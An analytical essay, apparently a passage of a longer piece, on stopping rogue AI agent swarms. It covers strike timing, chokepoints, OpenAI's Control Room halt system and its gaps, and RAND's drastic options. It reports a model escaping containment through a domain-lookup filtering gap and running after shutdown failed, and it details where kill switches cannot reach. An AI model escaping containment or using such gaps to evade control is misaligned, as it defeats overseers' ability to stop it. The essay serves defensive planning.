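Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an agent, and the number doubles every three days. Defenders can remove 90% of them today, or prepare for nine days and then remove 99%. They can also do both, but the copies that survive the first removal may learn from it how to avoid the second.

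| Plan | Copies on day 9, before any second strike | Copies left after it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now only | 800 | 800 |
| Wait, then remove 99% | 8,000 | 80 |
| Strike now, then remove 99% | 800 | 8 |
| Strike now, then remove only 90% | 800 | 80 |
| Strike now, then remove only 50% | 800 | 400 |

Waiting leaves fewer copies than a single early strike, but it lets ten times as many operate during the nine days. Striking both times is best if the survivors learn little from the first strike. In this example, the early strike increases the final number only if it reduces the second strike's success rate from 99% to below 90%. In general, an early strike that leaves a fraction *s* of the copies is worth making, even judged only by the final number, unless it multiplies the share that survives the later strike by more than 1/*s*.

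Some early attacks on botnets left defenders with a harder problem, and others did not. When defenders blocked a few hundred domain names a day, Conficker's author responded by adding a P2P channel, and later used it to update the machines that defenders thought they had locked down. GameOver Zeus's operators repaired their peer lists after the first attack in 2012, yet the next attack reached nearly all the bots.

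On the other hand, the same incomplete action kept Conficker's author from controlling millions of computers that ran the older versions. Partial action can deny control to a botnet operator, or to a criminal who directs a group of agents, even if it cleans none of the infected machines. For agents without an operator, the equivalent is to take away something they need, such as stolen passwords or a rented server.

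This favours acting early if the outbreak is small, if it is spreading fast, or if the first strike uses a method that defenders won't need later. Closing a fraudulent cloud account, for example, reveals only that somebody noticed the account. But exploiting the only known flaw in how the agents communicate could spoil a complete strike a week later, so it may be worth waiting to use that flaw until the complete strike is ready.

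### Where each kind of agent can be stopped

A chokepoint is a resource that every copy needs and only a few parties control. A public dispute arose in September 2026 over whether AI agents have better chokepoints than botnets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security specialists whether they agreed with him.

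Several thought the idea far-fetched. One of them, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said attackers must either use a commercial model, whose developer can cut them off, or pay for the computing power to run an open one. He called either constraint "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet."

Others replied that agents could do great harm without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said they would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers. This is a good reason not to judge the danger by the number of machines, but it doesn't affect Lee's point about how to stop the agents.

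| | Hosted model | Open weights | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | The developer can refuse every call | None | None |
| Cloud accounts | Closing one stops a harness that can restart almost anywhere | Closing one stops the copies on it | The same, but fewer providers have enough chips |
| Payments | For access to the model | For rented chips | For many rented chips |
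| Chips | The developer or its cloud provider controls them | Each server's owner controls them | The same, probably in larger groups |

The model interface is the strongest of these chokepoints as long as the agents depend on it. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that in a number of cases malicious users had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. This is the same kind of displacement that moved spam from one hosting company to another. The switch may still help defenders if the open model is less capable, but it puts the agents beyond the reach of the one company that could have stopped them all.

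If the agents run on open weights, the next option is to go to the cloud provider, which can suspend an account and stop every copy running on it. The provider can also see which customers use high-end chips. But it can't easily tell a rogue copy from a legitimate one, since companies run the same open models for ordinary purposes. It would need other evidence, such as a stolen password, a strange pattern of connections or a report from a victim.

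Defenders can use payments to identify people as well as to cut them off. PayPal's records helped investigators find the man accused of running Rapper Bot, and a provider that checks its customers' identities would make it harder for an agent to open accounts under invented names. But an agent could use stolen payment details or go through small resellers that check less carefully. If it breaks into somebody else's server, defenders have no payment to block.

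In that case the server's owner has the most direct control and can disconnect the machine or turn it off, but finding the right owners is difficult. A stolen frontier model would probably need so many chips in one place that relatively few data centres could run it. Small open models could run in far more places, including on chips bought at retail, which neither a cloud provider nor a payment company would see.

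### What a 35-second halt reaches

Developers have begun to build systems for stopping agents on their own computers. An incident on 20 September 2026 gave OpenAI a strong reason to do so. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal model, while trying to answer a research question, found a gap in the filtering of domain lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

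In November OpenAI described a central system that can stop such a job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks jobs that run models on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, places this kind of control alongside safeguards for internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

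The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. A model must request each new piece of output from an inference engine, the software that runs it. When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room marks that job as ended. The engine checks for this mark before it answers the next request, and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engine keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

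If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it. Refusing all requests is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes time and money, but on a public service it would cut off every customer.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to act. With September's timings, a decision made as soon as the member of staff acknowledged the alarm would have ended the run after about 19 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. OpenAI told members of Congress on 2 September that its staff had 30 minutes to check whether a serious alert was real, and that it was working towards fully automatic shutdown. A faster shutdown would not have helped in June, when its staff looked at a warning about the agents that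 later attacked Hugging Face and decided that the run could continue.

Control Room also stops only the model's next output. A program that an agent has already started on another company's server keeps running, and a stolen password still works. OpenAI's public services have a separate system for taking models offline. Control Room can't stop a copy running somewhere else, whether of a stolen OpenAI model or an open model from another developer.

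The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July 2026, has the same gap. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend powerful models, and the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. This would give the government a prepared way to reach the developers of hosted models, which the RAND players lacked. But no developer could shut down copies running from weights that other people had already downloaded.

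### RAND's last resorts

If agents had spread around the world and threatened people's survival, a government might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that hunts or crowds out the rogue copies.

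A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and many data centres have similar protection.

The pulse is also strong over only a small part of the area it reaches. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but Vermeer estimates that the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere takes time to recover from each one.

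Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The damage to power grids might also harm people more than it harmed the agents, especially if the agents had backups or protected machines. Vermeer concludes that the option is probably not viable. If defenders knew which data centres the agents were using, they could cut the power there instead.

Shutting down the internet would leave the hardware intact, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it. The first targets the system networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and other networks' monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically.

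The second way is to shut down the root servers, where domain name lookups start. This is the more practical choice because twelve organisations run them, nine based in the United States and three in allied countries. Many other servers keep copies of the root data, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.

Vermeer doubts that losing domain names would stop a clever AI, since it could use numeric addresses directly. Botnets suggest that an AI wouldn't need to be clever to do this. Sality's bots followed fixed rules and found one another through stored addresses for 18 years. Shutting down the root servers would therefore cut off most human users but wouldn't stop agents using a design that Sality's operator adopted in 2008.

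The third way is to disconnect the landing points of undersea cables and the internet exchanges, which are the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables, so nobody could cut them all. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. That would slow the agents' spread, particularly if each new copy required transferring more than 100 gigabytes of weights, but private links and satellites would remain.

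None of these shutdowns would remove any copies, and defenders would still have to find them, without using the internet. Hosted agents would lose contact with their model, but the developer could cut them off anyway without harming anyone else.

The third option would use narrow AI tools with little freedom to choose their own goals. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power that the rogue agents need. The other would spread the same way but delete any rogue copies it found. Vermeer regards both as speculative and warns that defenders could lose control of them too.

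Botnets offer some evidence about each type. Mirai's descendants have removed one another from devices for years, and most of the devices have just passed from one criminal to another. Digital vermin might likewise replace a rogue agent on a server with another unwanted program. Removal tools have a better record. Police deleted Emotet with a false update, and an unknown sender shut down most of Mozi within days. Both used the botnet's own update channel, and Mozi's bots accepted the command because the sender had the right key. Rogue agents might not have an update channel or a key, so a removal tool might have to break into each server again.

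Vermeer concludes that existing tools would be unlikely to stop a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide, and that governments should therefore concentrate on prevention and joint planning. This conclusion covers only the most extreme case. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, which are closer to the methods that have worked against botnets.
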